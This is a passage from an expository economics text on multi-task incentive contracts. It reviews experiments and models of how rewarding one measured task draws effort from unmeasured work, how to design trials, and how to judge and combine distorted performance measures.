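A quarter of the agents chose the minimum effort on both tasks. All of them would have done so if everyone had been selfish, because no principal would have paid a bonus after the work was done. But a third chose at least 9 on both, and those who gave the maximum received more than 250 tokens on average for effort that cost them 150. Principals also paid about 25 tokens less for each unit of difference in effort between the tasks. Fehr and Schmidt explain this by supposing that some people will give up money to reduce an inequality that favours them. A principal of that kind can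 use a bonus to share the proceeds of the whole job.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about displacement. Principals chose the contracts themselves, and only 63 of the 330 offers were for piece rates, so the principals who made those offers may have been unusual. More important, every unit of effort cost the agents tokens from the start, so a selfish agent would have done the minimum of task 2 even for a fixed wage. The piece rate may therefore not have drawn effort away from task 2, even though agents paid that way neglected it.

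If people have effort to spare, they can produce more of what is rewarded without neglecting other work. In Fujian, hourly-paid workers who received the thank-you letter produced 21.1% more than at baseline, and when Hong and colleagues compared each worker's defect rate with the same worker's baseline, they found practically no change. Their conclusion that nothing in the production process forces faster workers to make more mistakes is a little too strong, because the estimate is imprecise and the simple averages in the table show more defects after the letter. Still, the results suggest that much of the extra output came from spare effort, and that the bonus then gave workers a reason to go further and cut corners.

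### Rewards that help one unrewarded task and hurt a rewarded one

In some jobs, rewarding one part of the work also improves the unrewarded part. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going? (2026)* describes a six-week experiment in the live-chat service of a very large company. Staff handled several randomly assigned customers at once, and the company offered a bonus for resolving cases it classed as difficult. Customer satisfaction on those cases rose by 5.8% relative to the control group's average. It rose by 8.5% on easy cases, which earned no bonus, and those customers were 6.7% less likely to come back with the same problem.

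The average gain on difficult cases hid a loss among the hardest ones, where satisfaction fell by 24.3%. A manager who looked only at the averages would call the two tasks complements and raise the bonus. According to the study, staff favoured cases in which they thought they could earn the bonus and neglected those that looked hopeless. Abler staff and those with heavier workloads did this more strongly.

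The equal compensation principle explains the result if it is applied to effort rather than to the company's categories of cases. The bonus was the same for every difficult case, but another ten minutes on a nearly hopeless one added little to the chance of earning it, so the reward for that time was low. The principle does not explain why easy cases improved. Perhaps staff gave other customers the time they saved on nearly hopeless cases, or perhaps a run of solved cases made them work faster at everything.

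Differences between workers can also hide an incentive's effect when only the average is reported. In *Making the Right Call*, Clemens and Sauermann (2023) examined how a generous call-centre bonus with clear thresholds affected both rewarded and unrewarded measures. The bonus had no effect on average performance, but high-skilled workers became more likely to meet the targets. Unlike a constant rate, a threshold gives an incentive only to workers who expect to reach it.

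A null result can also mean that the study had little chance of detecting an effect. In 2002 the British government piloted a team bonus at Jobcentre Plus, the agency that finds work for unemployed people and pays their benefits. All the staff of a district earned a bonus if the district met at least two of five targets, and meeting all five was worth about 8% of average pay. The agency counted job placements every month in each office, but it measured service quality only once a quarter for each district, using surveys of employers, samples of cases and assessors who posed as customers.

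Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives in the Public Sector*, found no significant effect on placements overall, but estimated an average gain of 21% in offices with fewer than 12 front-line staff. They attributed this gain to colleagues being able to monitor each other. But when they left out offices that the agency reorganised, mostly in the last two months of the scheme, the estimated difference between small and medium-sized offices shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

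They found no clear change in quality either, and offer two possible explanations. The scheme may have failed to improve quality because the measures were too noisy and too remote from any one person's work, or it may have protected quality because districts could not earn anything from placements alone. With only 90 districts, 17 of them in the scheme, the study was unlikely to detect a moderate fall in quality. The bonus also rewarded quality, so the study does not test what happens to unrewarded work.

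### Whether the principal gains or loses

There is good evidence that people respond to a reward they think they can earn, though the results from the job centres and the call centre show that a bonus may not change average performance. There is also good but narrower evidence that people take effort away from unrewarded work when nobody can see them do it. It is much harder to show that the principal ends up worse off, and few of these studies tested for it.

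Hong and colleagues report that output net of defects rose in Fujian under every method they used. That measure treats a defect as no worse than a missing unit, so it does not settle whether the firm gained. If each unit offers one opportunity for a mistake, the averages for hourly-paid workers give a rough estimate of 89 units an hour with 2.1 mistakes after the letter, and 117 units with 3.7 mistakes under the bonus. Output rose by 28 units an hour and mistakes by 1.6, so before counting the bonus payments, the firm would have lost only if a mistake cost it more than the value of about 17 units.

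That is unlikely for a badly packed wall clock. But assembling and packing each alarm involved five steps at which a worker could make a mistake. At the same defect rates, this lowers the critical figure to about 3.5 units, and an alarm that fails during a burglary could easily cost the manufacturer more than that in lost business.

The bonus also raised the wage cost of each unit by about a fifth, because pay rose by about 40% while output was 16.2% higher than with the letter. The return was worst for piece-rate workers. In one of their sessions the average bonus was 25 yuan on top of a daily wage of 60 to 65, while piece-rate workers as a whole produced only 3.7% more. The researchers chose a bonus large enough to get a response and were not trying to maximise profit, but these factories might well have lost money on the scheme even if quality had been perfect.

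In Fehr and Schmidt's experiment, principals earned an average of 67 tokens from a piece-rate contract and 237 from a bonus contract, and agents also earned more under the bonus. This is the clearest loss from rewarding a single task in any of these experiments, though the comparison is with a promised bonus, not a fixed wage. The loss also depends on a benefit function that makes the two tasks worth far more together than apart. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that with selfish players, the piece rate would yield a profit of 40 and the bonus zero.

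The Jobcentre Plus scheme was good value only under favourable assumptions. Burgess and colleagues calculate that if the agency had confined the scheme to small offices, each extra placement would have cost £74, and that getting the same result by hiring more staff would have cost over four times as much. These figures depend on the 21% gain, which is itself uncertain, and do not account for quality.

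The experiments give decent evidence that rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, but much less evidence that the resulting loss usually outweighs the gain in measured work. The theory does not require the loss to be larger than the gain.

### The unmeasured work that researchers can measure

Researchers have to measure unmeasured work to study it, and this biases the evidence. Those who rely on a firm's records can study only the aspects of quality that the firm recorded. Workers usually know about these records and expect a manager to look at them. Such studies therefore cover the workplaces where people have the most reason to keep up the quality of their unrewarded work, and will tend to find that they do.

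Hong and colleagues partly solved this problem by creating records that neither the workers nor their managers would normally have had. But their inspectors could see only mistakes in finished products. If the bonus also made workers less willing to help a slow colleague or look after their tools, the experiment would not have detected it.

Neglect of unmeasured work is hardest to detect in jobs like teaching, the kind that prompted the theory. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which paying teachers for results improved the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. This is evidence against a strong version of the objection to test-based pay, since teachers could have neglected the other measured work and did not. But opponents were worried about curiosity and expression, and a decline in these would have shown up only if it affected something the researchers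 recorded.

The true losses are not necessarily larger than the published ones. People may do the least measurable parts of a job out of pride or affection, and keep doing them whatever the bonus. Researchers can also overstate losses by recording many outcomes and reporting only the one that got worse. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce found a similar problem in tests of psychologists' long-standing argument that paying people for an enjoyable task lowers their performance by spoiling their interest in it. They reviewed more than 100 of these tests and point out that the typical experiment does not report a full set of performance measures, and that the missing ones might contradict the argument.

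### Running a trial before launch

A principal who plans to introduce a reward can learn more by testing it on their own staff than by extrapolating from clock factories. They can use Hong and colleagues' design with few changes, collecting baseline data, giving the reward to a random part of the staff, and tracking some valuable work that is not rewarded. They should track the work whose neglect would do the most damage, even if it is awkward to measure. A measure that is too slow or expensive for setting monthly pay may be practical for a trial of a few weeks.

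Whether staff should know about the record depends on what will happen after launch. If managers will keep checking quality, they should check it openly in the trial too. When an employer cannot pay for some of the work, Hong and colleagues recommend observing it and perhaps publishing the results. If the checks will stop after launch, an open trial will be misleading, because staff will take care only while it lasts. Inspecting finished work after a shift can avoid this problem and is easier to justify than watching people in secret. In either case, the principal should keep the record out of appraisals so that it does not become another thing the scheme rewards.

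To isolate the effect of a reward, the control group must receive everything except the reward. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the output of hourly-paid workers rose 50.1% from the baseline with the bonus, but 21.1 points of that increase appeared after a letter that offered no money. Comparing the bonus only with the baseline would have credited it with the whole increase. Jobcentre Plus had districts without the scheme to serve as controls, but no usable figures from the year before because it had redrawn the district boundaries. Burgess and colleagues therefore could not check whether the two groups of offices had been following the same trend before the scheme began.

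Giving everyone a turn with the reward, as in Fujian, seems fair to staff and allows each person's output to be compared with and without it. The results can mislead if the order matters, as it apparently did there. In the first round after the baseline, hourly-paid workers with the bonus produced 34.7% more than before, and those with only the letter 21.6% more. When the groups swapped, the figures were 62.2% and 16.4%. The advantage of the bonus therefore rose from about 13 percentage points to 46. The group that received the bonus second had had an extra day's practice and may have heard what their colleagues had earned. A firm that uses this design should report each round separately rather than rely on the average.

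A trial large enough to show a gain in output can easily be too small to show a loss of quality. Suppose output varies between workers with a standard deviation of a fifth of the average, which is typical of the larger Fujian sessions. Detecting a 16% rise then takes about 25 workers in each group, if the principal wants an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. For a defect rate that goes from p₁ to p₂, the number of items to inspect in each group is roughly

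n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the defect rate from 2% to 3% requires about 3,800 items per group if mistakes are independent. In practice, some workers are more careless than others. If inspectors check *m* items from each worker, and ρ is the correlation between mistakes by the same worker, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many items. With 150 items per worker and a correlation of only 0.01, that means about 9,500 items from 63 workers in each group. Good baseline data would reduce both requirements. Without such data, a firm that tried the bonus on 25 people would probably see output rise, find no significant change in defects, and launch the scheme even though it had increased the defect rate by 50%.

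It is safer to ask how bad the loss of quality could be, given the data, than whether it is significant. If v is the value of a unit of output and c the cost of a defect, the net gain from the reward is

v × (extra output) − c × (extra defects) − (extra pay)

The principal can calculate this using the highest number of extra defects that is plausible given the trial results. If the result is still positive, the uncertainty about quality does not matter much. If it is negative, the principal can either run a longer trial or lower the rate.

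Length also matters because people need time to discover what a scheme lets them neglect. Some of Fehr and Schmidt's agents on piece rates put 3 to 5 units into the unrewarded task at first, but only the minimum by the last two rounds. The Fujian bonus lasted only one working day. A trial should therefore run until both outcomes have settled, and the principal should keep recording the unrewarded one for a while after launch.

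The principal should also decide in advance which groups to examine separately, such as the hardest cases or the least experienced staff, because the live-chat company's average would have hidden the customers it was failing. The trial should use the scheme exactly as it will operate. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) reports an experiment at 294 car dealerships that randomly varied only the timing of sales bonuses. Some dealerships were paid in advance and had to return the money if they missed their target. The estimates were imprecise but pointed to a substantial loss from paying in advance, which behavioural economists had expected to raise productivity.

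## Judging a single performance measure

A trial can show what a reward does, but the principal must first choose a measure to reward. In the examples so far, each measure recorded one task, accurately or with noise, but most real measures reflect several things at once. A test score rises with pupils' basic skills, but also with practice at guessing multiple-choice answers. A company's annual earnings rise if its managers find new customers, but also if they put off maintenance. The principal needs to know which actions will raise the measure and what those actions are worth.

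The one-task model does not help in judging a performance measure because, as Gibbons (2001) notes in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, it assumes a firm can pay for "output", meaning everything of value that the agent contributes. He is embarrassed that such a model "cannot even express Kerr's title", since it has no gap between A, which the firm rewards, and B, which it hopes for. In one of his examples of that gap, H.J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady earnings growth by shifting shipment dates and paying in advance for services, both at some cost to the firm.

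### A loss that does not depend on risk

Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective generally fail to give first-best incentives, even if the agent does not mind risk.

In the single-task model, the loss disappears if the agent does not mind risk, but with several tasks it can remain. Suppose a firm can pay only for revenue, and a salesperson can raise revenue either by finding customers or by offering discounts that wipe out the profit. A higher commission rate encourages both, so no rate can reward finding customers without also rewarding discounts, even if the salesperson does not mind risk.

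A measure is congruent if the mix of efforts that raises it is the same as the mix that raises the principal's benefit, and distorted otherwise. Noise is a separate fault, so a measure can be distorted without being noisy, and vice versa.

### The angle between measure and benefit

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie worked out the usual model of a distorted measure in 1994. It attaches two numbers to each task. A unit of effort on task i is worth dᵢ to the principal and raises the measure by yᵢ. If d·t stands for d₁t₁ + … + dₙtₙ, and similarly for other pairs of lists, the model is

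benefit = d·t

measure = y·t + ε

cost of effort = ½t·t

Under this cost function, all tasks are equally tiring and work on one does not affect the cost of another. As before, ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ², r is the agent's risk aversion, and pay is a fixed sum plus α times the measure.

One more unit of effort on task i raises pay by αyᵢ and costs the agent tᵢ, so the agent chooses tᵢ = αyᵢ. The principal can therefore make the agent work harder by raising α, but cannot change the proportions in which the agent divides the effort. Those depend entirely on y. With these efforts, the surplus is

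α(d·y) − ½α²(y·y) − ½rα²σ²

A small rise in α adds d·y − α(y·y + rσ²) per unit. At the best rate this is zero, which gives

**α = d·y / (y·y + rσ²)**

and a surplus of ½(d·y)² / (y·y + rσ²). If the parties could contract on effort directly, they would set tᵢ = dᵢ and obtain ½d·d. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, compared the two and split the surplus into three factors:

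**surplus = first-best surplus × cos²θ × 1 / (1 + rσ²/y·y)**

Here θ is the angle between the vectors d and y, and cos²θ = (d·y)² / [(d·d)(y·y)]. Baker proposed cos θ as a measure of congruity in 2000 and again in 2002, as Thiele (2008) recounts in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*. Budde's squared version is the share of the first-best surplus that remains after distortion, before any loss from risk.

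Geometry explains the square in cos²θ. Leaving risk aside, the surplus from any efforts t equals ½d·d minus half the squared distance between t and d. The principal therefore wants t as close to d as possible, but the agent will only choose points along the arrow y. The closest of these is where a perpendicular from d meets y. By Pythagoras's theorem, the surplus at that point is half its squared distance from the origin, which equals ½cos²θ times d·d.

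### Worked cases without noise

Suppose a school values effort on basic skills and effort on curiosity equally, so that d = (1, 1). The table compares several measures, assuming no noise. In the last two rows, the teacher can also do something that raises the measure but has no value.

| Measure | d | y | Best rate | Efforts | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 100% |
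| Gives one task too much weight | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.4 | 1.2, 0.4 | 80% |
| Omits one task | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 50% |
| Includes a worthless action | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | ½ | ½, ½ | 50% |
| Omits a task and includes a worthless action | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | ½ | ½, 0, ½ | 25% |

A distorted measure can do little harm. If an hour spent on basic skills raises the score three times as much as an hour spent on curiosity, the school keeps four-fifths of the possible surplus, because the teacher does some of both. The loss is much greater if time spent on curiosity does not affect the score at all.

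In the last row, the third action might be practice at exam technique that teaches nothing else. This is the simplest form of gaming, an action with a positive y and a d of zero. At the best rate, the teacher puts half of their effort into it. If the school paid a rate of 1, the teacher would put a full unit of effort into basic skills and another into exam technique. The benefit and the cost of effort would both be 1, leaving no surplus.

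Omitting a task and including a worthless one cause the same loss in the table, but the best rate differs. When the measure's only flaw is that it omits curiosity, the best rate stays at 1, since a lower rate would reduce work on basic skills without encouraging anything else. Including the worthless action halves the best rate. Gaming is therefore a reason to weaken a reward even if the tasks do not compete for the agent's time. Gibbons notes that this cost function excludes such competition, which was the reason for weak incentives in the earlier models. Both reasons may apply in a real school.

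Some gaming does actual harm, which makes d negative. Gibbons describes the auto-repair shops of the retailer Sears, which paid mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and California officials prepared to close the business throughout the state. Sears abolished its commission plan in 1992. In the school example, if a unit of exam technique did as much harm as a unit of basic skills did good, d·y would be zero and so would the best rate.

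### Scale and noise

The best rate also depends on the units of the measure, so a low rate does not necessarily mean a weak incentive. Without noise, Gibbons writes the best rate as the length of the arrow d divided by the length of y, times cos θ. If the school marked its test out of 1,000 instead of 10, every y would be a hundred times larger and the best rate a hundred times smaller, but teachers would work as before.

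Changing the units does not reduce the loss from noise either, because the standard deviation of the noise changes in the same proportion. That loss depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, y·y/σ². The larger this ratio is relative to r, the closer the last factor in Budde's formula is to 1.

A principal may have to choose between a precise but distorted measure and a congruent but noisy one. Suppose the school could pay for test scores, with y = (3, 1) and rσ² = 1, or for examiners' marks on a portfolio of pupils' work, with y = (1, 1) and rσ² = 2. Paying for test scores yields 0.8 × 1/1.1, or 73%, of the first-best surplus, while paying for portfolio marks yields only 50%. The portfolio becomes the better measure if the school can reduce rσ² for the portfolio marks below 0.75, perhaps by having several examiners mark each portfolio.

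Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, but this is true by assumption in his version of the model, where the agent does not mind risk. According to Sloof and van Praag's *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2014), Baker's 2002 paper made the more cautious claim that distortion may be the critical problem in most incentive contracts. The formula supports neither view, since its two factors multiply and either can be close to zero.

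Firms seem to pay attention to both risk and distortion. Van der Stede and Vargus (2007), in *Performance Measure Properties*, examined the incentives of managers at car dealerships. Dealerships gave the most weight to measures with less risk, distortion and room for manipulation. The study compares measures used for one kind of job, so it matches the formula more closely than the studies Prendergast reviewed. It does not show whether dealerships that chose this way made more money.

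### Why past correlation can mislead

Choosing the measure that best tracked the principal's benefit in past records can be a mistake, because a correlation can come from noise. Sloof and van Praag report that firms often choose measures by their correlation with the value of the company.

Suppose the benefit has its own noise, so that it equals d·t + η, and everyone has earned a fixed wage and put in the same effort t every year. The benefit then varies only because of η and the measure only because of ε, so the correlation between them in the records is the correlation between η and ε. It contains no information about d or y, which determine what the agent will do once pay depends on the measure.

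Gibbons uses Baker's example of a division's earnings and the company's share price. Booms and recessions affect both, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only the manager's short-run actions, while the share price also reflects actions whose benefits come later. A manager paid for earnings has no reason to take those later-benefit actions, however closely earnings and the share price have moved together.

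In an extreme case, a measure that responds only to a worthless action could share all its noise with the benefit. Its past correlation with the benefit would be perfect, but paying for it would achieve nothing. Another measure might have y = d and noise unrelated to the benefit's noise. Its correlation with the benefit in the same records would be zero, yet paying for it would achieve the first-best if the agent did not mind risk.

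If effort did vary in the past, the records contain some information about d and y, but only for the things people were then doing. Sloof and van Praag give the example of client satisfaction as a measure for sales staff. Before anyone is paid for it, satisfaction may be a good sign of who is serving customers well. Once it affects pay, staff can raise it more easily by selling too cheaply or giving products away. Since they had little reason to do so before, no amount of old data would reveal how strongly those actions affect the measure. (This loss of association is the basis of a before-and-after test for distortion by Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*.)

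It is therefore more useful to list the ways an agent could raise the measure, including those nobody uses now, and ask what each is worth to the principal. Those that take the least effort deserve the most attention, because the agent will use them more for a given reward.

### When some tasks are harder than others

The index cos²θ depends only on d and y, not on how hard each action is for the agent, because the model assumes that all tasks are equally hard and independent. If they are not, the index can be badly wrong.

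The measure that keeps half the surplus in the table has d = (1, 1) and y = (1, 0). If the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises four times as steeply as that of the measured one, the agent would do only a quarter of a unit of the unmeasured task even in the first-best. Omitting that task therefore loses little, and the measure keeps 80% of the surplus. If the marginal cost of the measured task rises four times as steeply instead, the measure keeps only 20%. The cosine index is 50% in both cases.

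Thiele distinguishes the congruity of a measure from the distortion of the agent's effort. A congruent measure leads to the first-best mix of efforts whichever tasks the agent finds difficult. A distorted measure never leads to that mix, and the size of the resulting loss depends on the agent's abilities. The better of two distorted measures can therefore differ between two people in identical jobs.

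When the agent is risk-averse, a congruent measure can be worse than a distorted one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Schnedler (2006) proved in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics* that the congruent measure is better regardless of how much effort on each task is worth only if all tasks are equally costly and independent. Suppose a unit of effort on task 1 is worth nine times as much as one on task 2, but its marginal cost rises ten times as steeply. If the agent's risk aversion equals the signal-to-noise ratio, the best measure with that ratio responds only 1.6 times as strongly to task 1 as to task 2, while a congruent measure would respond nine times as strongly.

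When the agent is risk-averse, a measure tilted towards the easier task can be better than a congruent one. People respond more to a reward for easy work, so the tilt lets the principal obtain more effort for the same exposure to risk. The agent divides effort less well between the tasks, but up to a point the benefit outweighs this. If the agent is risk-neutral, a congruent measure achieves the first-best, so no other measure can beat it.

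### A distorted measure that beats a congruent one

Budde worked through a case in which the tasks are complements. Only task 1 has value, so d = (1, 0), and the cost of effort is

t₁² − t₁t₂ + t₂²

The middle term means that work on task 2 makes task 1 easier. Task 1 might be visiting customers and task 2 studying the products, which earns nothing by itself but makes the visits easier. In the first-best outcome, the agent does ⅔ of a unit of task 1 and ⅓ of a unit of task 2. The benefit is ⅔ and the cost is ⅓, so the surplus is ⅓.

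The principal can use a congruent measure, t₁ plus noise with variance 1, or a distorted measure, t₁ + t₂ plus noise with variance 2. Both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

With the congruent measure, the agent's conditions are 2t₁ − t₂ = α and 2t₂ − t₁ = 0, so the efforts are ⅔α and ⅓α, which are in the first-best proportions. The surplus is ⅔α − ⅓α² − ½rα², which equals 2/(6 + 9r) at the best rate.

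With the distorted measure, the agent sets both marginal costs equal to α by doing α units of each task. The surplus is α − α² − rα², which equals 1/(4 + 4r) at the best rate. The table gives both results for several values of r.

| Risk aversion, r | Surplus, congruent measure | Surplus, distorted measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.333** | 0.250 |
| 1 | **0.133** | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.048 | **0.050** |
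| 10 | 0.021 | **0.023** |

The distorted measure is better whenever r is above 2, but its advantage never exceeds 12.5%, and at r = 2 either measure yields only a quarter of the first-best surplus. At r = 0, the distorted measure is 25% worse. The example disproves a general rule, but a principal who followed the rule here would lose little.

The cosine index is also a poor measure of the loss from distortion. It is ½ for the distorted measure, but with no risk aversion that measure yields a surplus of ¼, which is ¾ of the possible ⅓. The index treats all effort on task 2 as waste, although some of it makes the valuable task easier.

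To correct the index, let K be the matrix whose entries are C₁₁, C₁₂ and so on, the rates at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of another. Here the diagonal entries are 2 and the others are −1. The agent's efforts are then αK⁻¹y, where K⁻¹ is the inverse of K, and the corrected index is

**(d·K⁻¹y)² / [(y·K⁻¹y)(d·K⁻¹d)]**

In the example, d·K⁻¹y = 1, y·K⁻¹y = 2 and d·K⁻¹d = ⅔, so the corrected index is 1/(4/3) = ¾. (Budde's printed formula has K instead of K⁻¹ in the last term, which would not give his figure of ¾.) If all tasks are equally costly and independent, the corrected index reduces to cos²θ. With the same correction, the noise factor becomes 1/(1 + rσ²/(y·K⁻¹y)).

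Schnedler arrived at the same adjustment for noise. He showed that a congruent measure is always best among measures with the same value of y·K⁻¹y/σ², rather than the same value of y·y/σ². In Budde's example, this adjusted ratio is 1 for the distorted measure and ⅔ for the congruent one, so the congruent measure is noisier by this ratio. If the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, that difference outweighs the distortion.

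Budde also shows that one can restore the original cosine by redefining the tasks so that they no longer affect each other's cost. But one of the new tasks in the example is proportional to t₂ − t₁, which nobody could use to describe a job because it would mean doing a negative amount of visiting customers.

These comparisons all assume linear pay. Christensen, Sabac and Tian, in *Ranking Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies*, derive conditions for ranking measures when the contract may take any form. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, extends the squared-cosine index to contracts that use several measures.

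### Comparing measures without knowing the agent's costs

The corrected index is harder to use than the cosine because, as Schnedler points out, it depends on the agent's costs, which are likely to be private. An agent who knows that reported costs will affect pay has a reason to misreport them. Schnedler thinks it would be hard, if not impossible, to design a choice of contracts that led the agent to reveal the true costs of many tasks.

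A principal can avoid part of this difficulty, because the formulas use costs only to predict how the agent will respond to pay. The quantity y·K⁻¹y is the amount by which average measured performance rises when the rate rises by one unit. Call it m. Similarly, d·K⁻¹y is the rise in the principal's benefit, which we can call b. In these terms, the best rate is

**α = b / (m + rσ²)**

and the gain over a fixed wage is ½b² / (m + rσ²). A trial can estimate both b and m directly, without asking anyone how tiring each task is.

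Suppose a trial pays $10 for each unit of a measure. Measured performance rises by 20 units, and the value of the work rises by $300. Dividing each increase by the $10 rate gives m = 2 and b = 30. If risk does not matter, the best rate is 30/2 = $15, which is the benefit gained for each extra unit of the measure. The predicted gain is $225. If rσ² is 1, the best rate falls to $10 and the gain to $150.

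Suppose that a trial of another measure, also at $10 a unit, raises measured performance by 10 units and the benefit by $200. Then b is 20 and m is 1, and the predicted gain without risk is only $200. The first measure is the better choice because the agent does more useful work under it, even though each extra unit of the second measure comes with more benefit ($20).

This method requires a way to value the whole job during the trial. It also assumes that responses stay proportional to the rate, which may not hold, especially with gaming. A salesperson might not look for a loophole for a $10 bonus but might for $15, and once they find one, b/m at the higher rate could be far below the trial estimate.

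## Combining measures and adding human judgement

When pay depends on a single measure, the principal controls how hard the agent works but not how the agent divides the effort. A second measure can give some control over the division too. Let y list the effect of each task on the first measure, and z the effect of each task on the second. If all tasks are equally costly and independent, as in the basic model of distortion, and the principal pays rates of α₁ and α₂, the agent's efforts are

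**t = α₁y + α₂z**

The first-best efforts equal d, the value of each task to the principal. If risk does not matter, the principal can therefore reach the first-best whenever some pair of rates makes α₁y + α₂z equal to d. Measures that allow this span d. With two tasks, any two measures are enough unless one is a multiple of the other. With ten tasks, the principal will usually need ten measures, though fewer are enough if they combine into d.

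Another exam in the same skills would respond to teachers' effort in the same proportions as the first, so it could not change how they divide that effort. It could still reduce risk, because errors in the two exams would partly cancel out. Thiele (2007) notes in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* that Feltham and Xie's 1994 article considered using diverse measures both to change how effort is divided and to reduce risk.

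### Two measures of a teacher's work

Suppose again that a school values basic skills and curiosity equally, so d = (1, 1). A unit of effort on basic skills raises the test score by 2, and a unit on curiosity raises it by 1, so y = (2, 1). Portfolio marks respond only to effort on curiosity, so z = (0, 1). The values of y and z come from an example by Budde.

If the school pays only for test scores, the best rate is 0.6. The teacher then puts 1.2 units into basic skills and 0.6 into curiosity, which yields 90% of the first-best surplus. Paying only for portfolio marks would yield 50%. If the school instead pays ½ for each measure, the teacher puts one unit into each task, which yields the full first-best surplus. Neither measure is congruent, but the test's bias towards basic skills offsets the portfolio's bias towards curiosity.

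Now suppose the portfolio marks are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk. If the noise in the two measures is independent, the best rates satisfy

d·y = α₁(y·y + rσ₁²) + α₂(y·z)

d·z = α₁(y·z) + α₂(z·z + rσ₂²)

The term y·z represents the overlap between the measures. If it is zero, each rate follows the formula for a single measure. The table gives the solutions to these equations for an exact test score and increasingly noisy portfolio marks. The last column shows the most the school could achieve if it insisted on equal rates, which keep the teacher's effort perfectly balanced.

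| Noise in portfolio marks, rσ₂² | Rate on score | Rate on portfolio | Effort on basic skills, curiosity | Surplus | Surplus with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 1.11, 0.78 | **0.94** | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.17, 0.67 | **0.92** | 0.67 |
| Portfolio not used | 0.60 | 0 | 1.20, 0.60 | 0.90 | n/a |

As the portfolio marks get noisier, the school should rely on them less and accept some imbalance. If it keeps perfect balance when rσ₂² is 1, it does slightly worse than if it ignored the portfolio. Thiele shows that perfect alignment is best only when the noise fits the measures in a particular way. In this example, if the two measures had independent noise, the variance of the noise in the score would have to be exactly three times that in the portfolio marks.

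The rate on the test score rises as the portfolio becomes a worse measure, whereas it fell when the tasks competed for the agent's energy. Here the tasks don't compete, and the test score also rewards curiosity to some extent, so it can replace part of the incentive the portfolio provided.

### Why a more sensitive measure may deserve less weight

Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021), in *Aggregated Estimates*, call Banker and Datar's 1989 work the standing authority on combining measures. Its rule for an agent with one task is that a measure should get more relative weight if it is less noisy or more sensitive to the agent's actions. But Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, found that with several tasks, a more sensitive measure does not necessarily get more weight, even if it is perfectly congruent.

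The school example shows how this can happen. Suppose an older test responded equally to both tasks, so that y was (1, 1). With no noise, the school would pay 1 for the score and nothing for the portfolio. It then adopts the test in the example, which is twice as sensitive to basic skills. The best rate on the score falls to ½, and the best rate on the portfolio rises to ½. If the sensitivity to basic skills doubles again, the best rates are ¼ and ¾. Each increase makes the score favour basic skills more heavily over the other task, so the school has to pay more for the portfolio to restore the balance.

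### The balanced scorecard

Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in 1992 to help managers track financial results alongside measures of customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. They were wary of turning it into a pay formula, because a manager could earn a large bonus by doing very well on a few objectives while falling short on others. They suggested paying bonuses only if results reached a minimum on all the critical measures, and later suggested using judgement.

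Budde examined this concern by defining "balanced" precisely. A set of measures is balanced if the agent cannot change one of them without also changing another or the principal's benefit. He proved that a balanced set spans d, because each measure in it must be a combination of d and the other measures that can be rearranged to give d. The right rates therefore give a risk-neutral agent first-best incentives. He concluded that a manager paid under such a formula might sometimes earn a bonus despite poor results in one area, but only by luck, not by neglecting that area.

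This is less reassuring than it seems, because balance is hard to achieve. In the earlier example, practising exam technique raises the test score and nothing else, so a scorecard of test scores and portfolio marks is not balanced. Suppose a unit of effort on basic skills or exam technique raises the score by 1, and a unit on curiosity raises the portfolio marks by 1. The best rates are ½ for the score and 1 for the portfolio marks, and the school gets 75% of the first-best surplus, compared with 25% from the score alone. To get the rest, it would have to record exam practice too and deduct pay for it at a rate of 1, which would give teachers a reason to hide it. A firm can check that its scorecard covers every goal in its strategy, but the scorecard also needs to cover every form of gaming, including any that nobody has tried yet.

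Some useful measures also cannot go into an enforceable contract. Accounting standards govern profit figures, but no comparable rules govern surveys of customers or staff, so a court may not be able to settle a dispute over survey results. Budde shows that if a balanced scorecard has no redundant measures, a contract that omits even one of them cannot achieve the first-best. The principal can still promise to take the omitted measure into account, but the promise only works if the agent believes it.

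### When a promise to reward good judgement is credible

A supervisor can often see what a metric misses. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied a firm that pays partly by formula and partly by a bonus for work that a supervisor judges valuable. Nobody can enforce the bonus in court, so once the work is done the firm can save money by claiming that it was poor. If the firm does this, workers will never trust such a promise again. The firm will therefore pay only if the future profit it would lose is worth at least as much as the bonus:

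**(V − V₀) / i ≥ b**

Here b is the bonus, V is the firm's expected profit per period if it keeps its promises, and V₀ is its expected profit per period after it breaks one. The discount rate, i, is higher when the relationship is more likely to end. With an interest rate of 5% a year and a one-in-five chance each year that the relationship ends, i is (0.05 + 0.20)/0.80, or about 31%.

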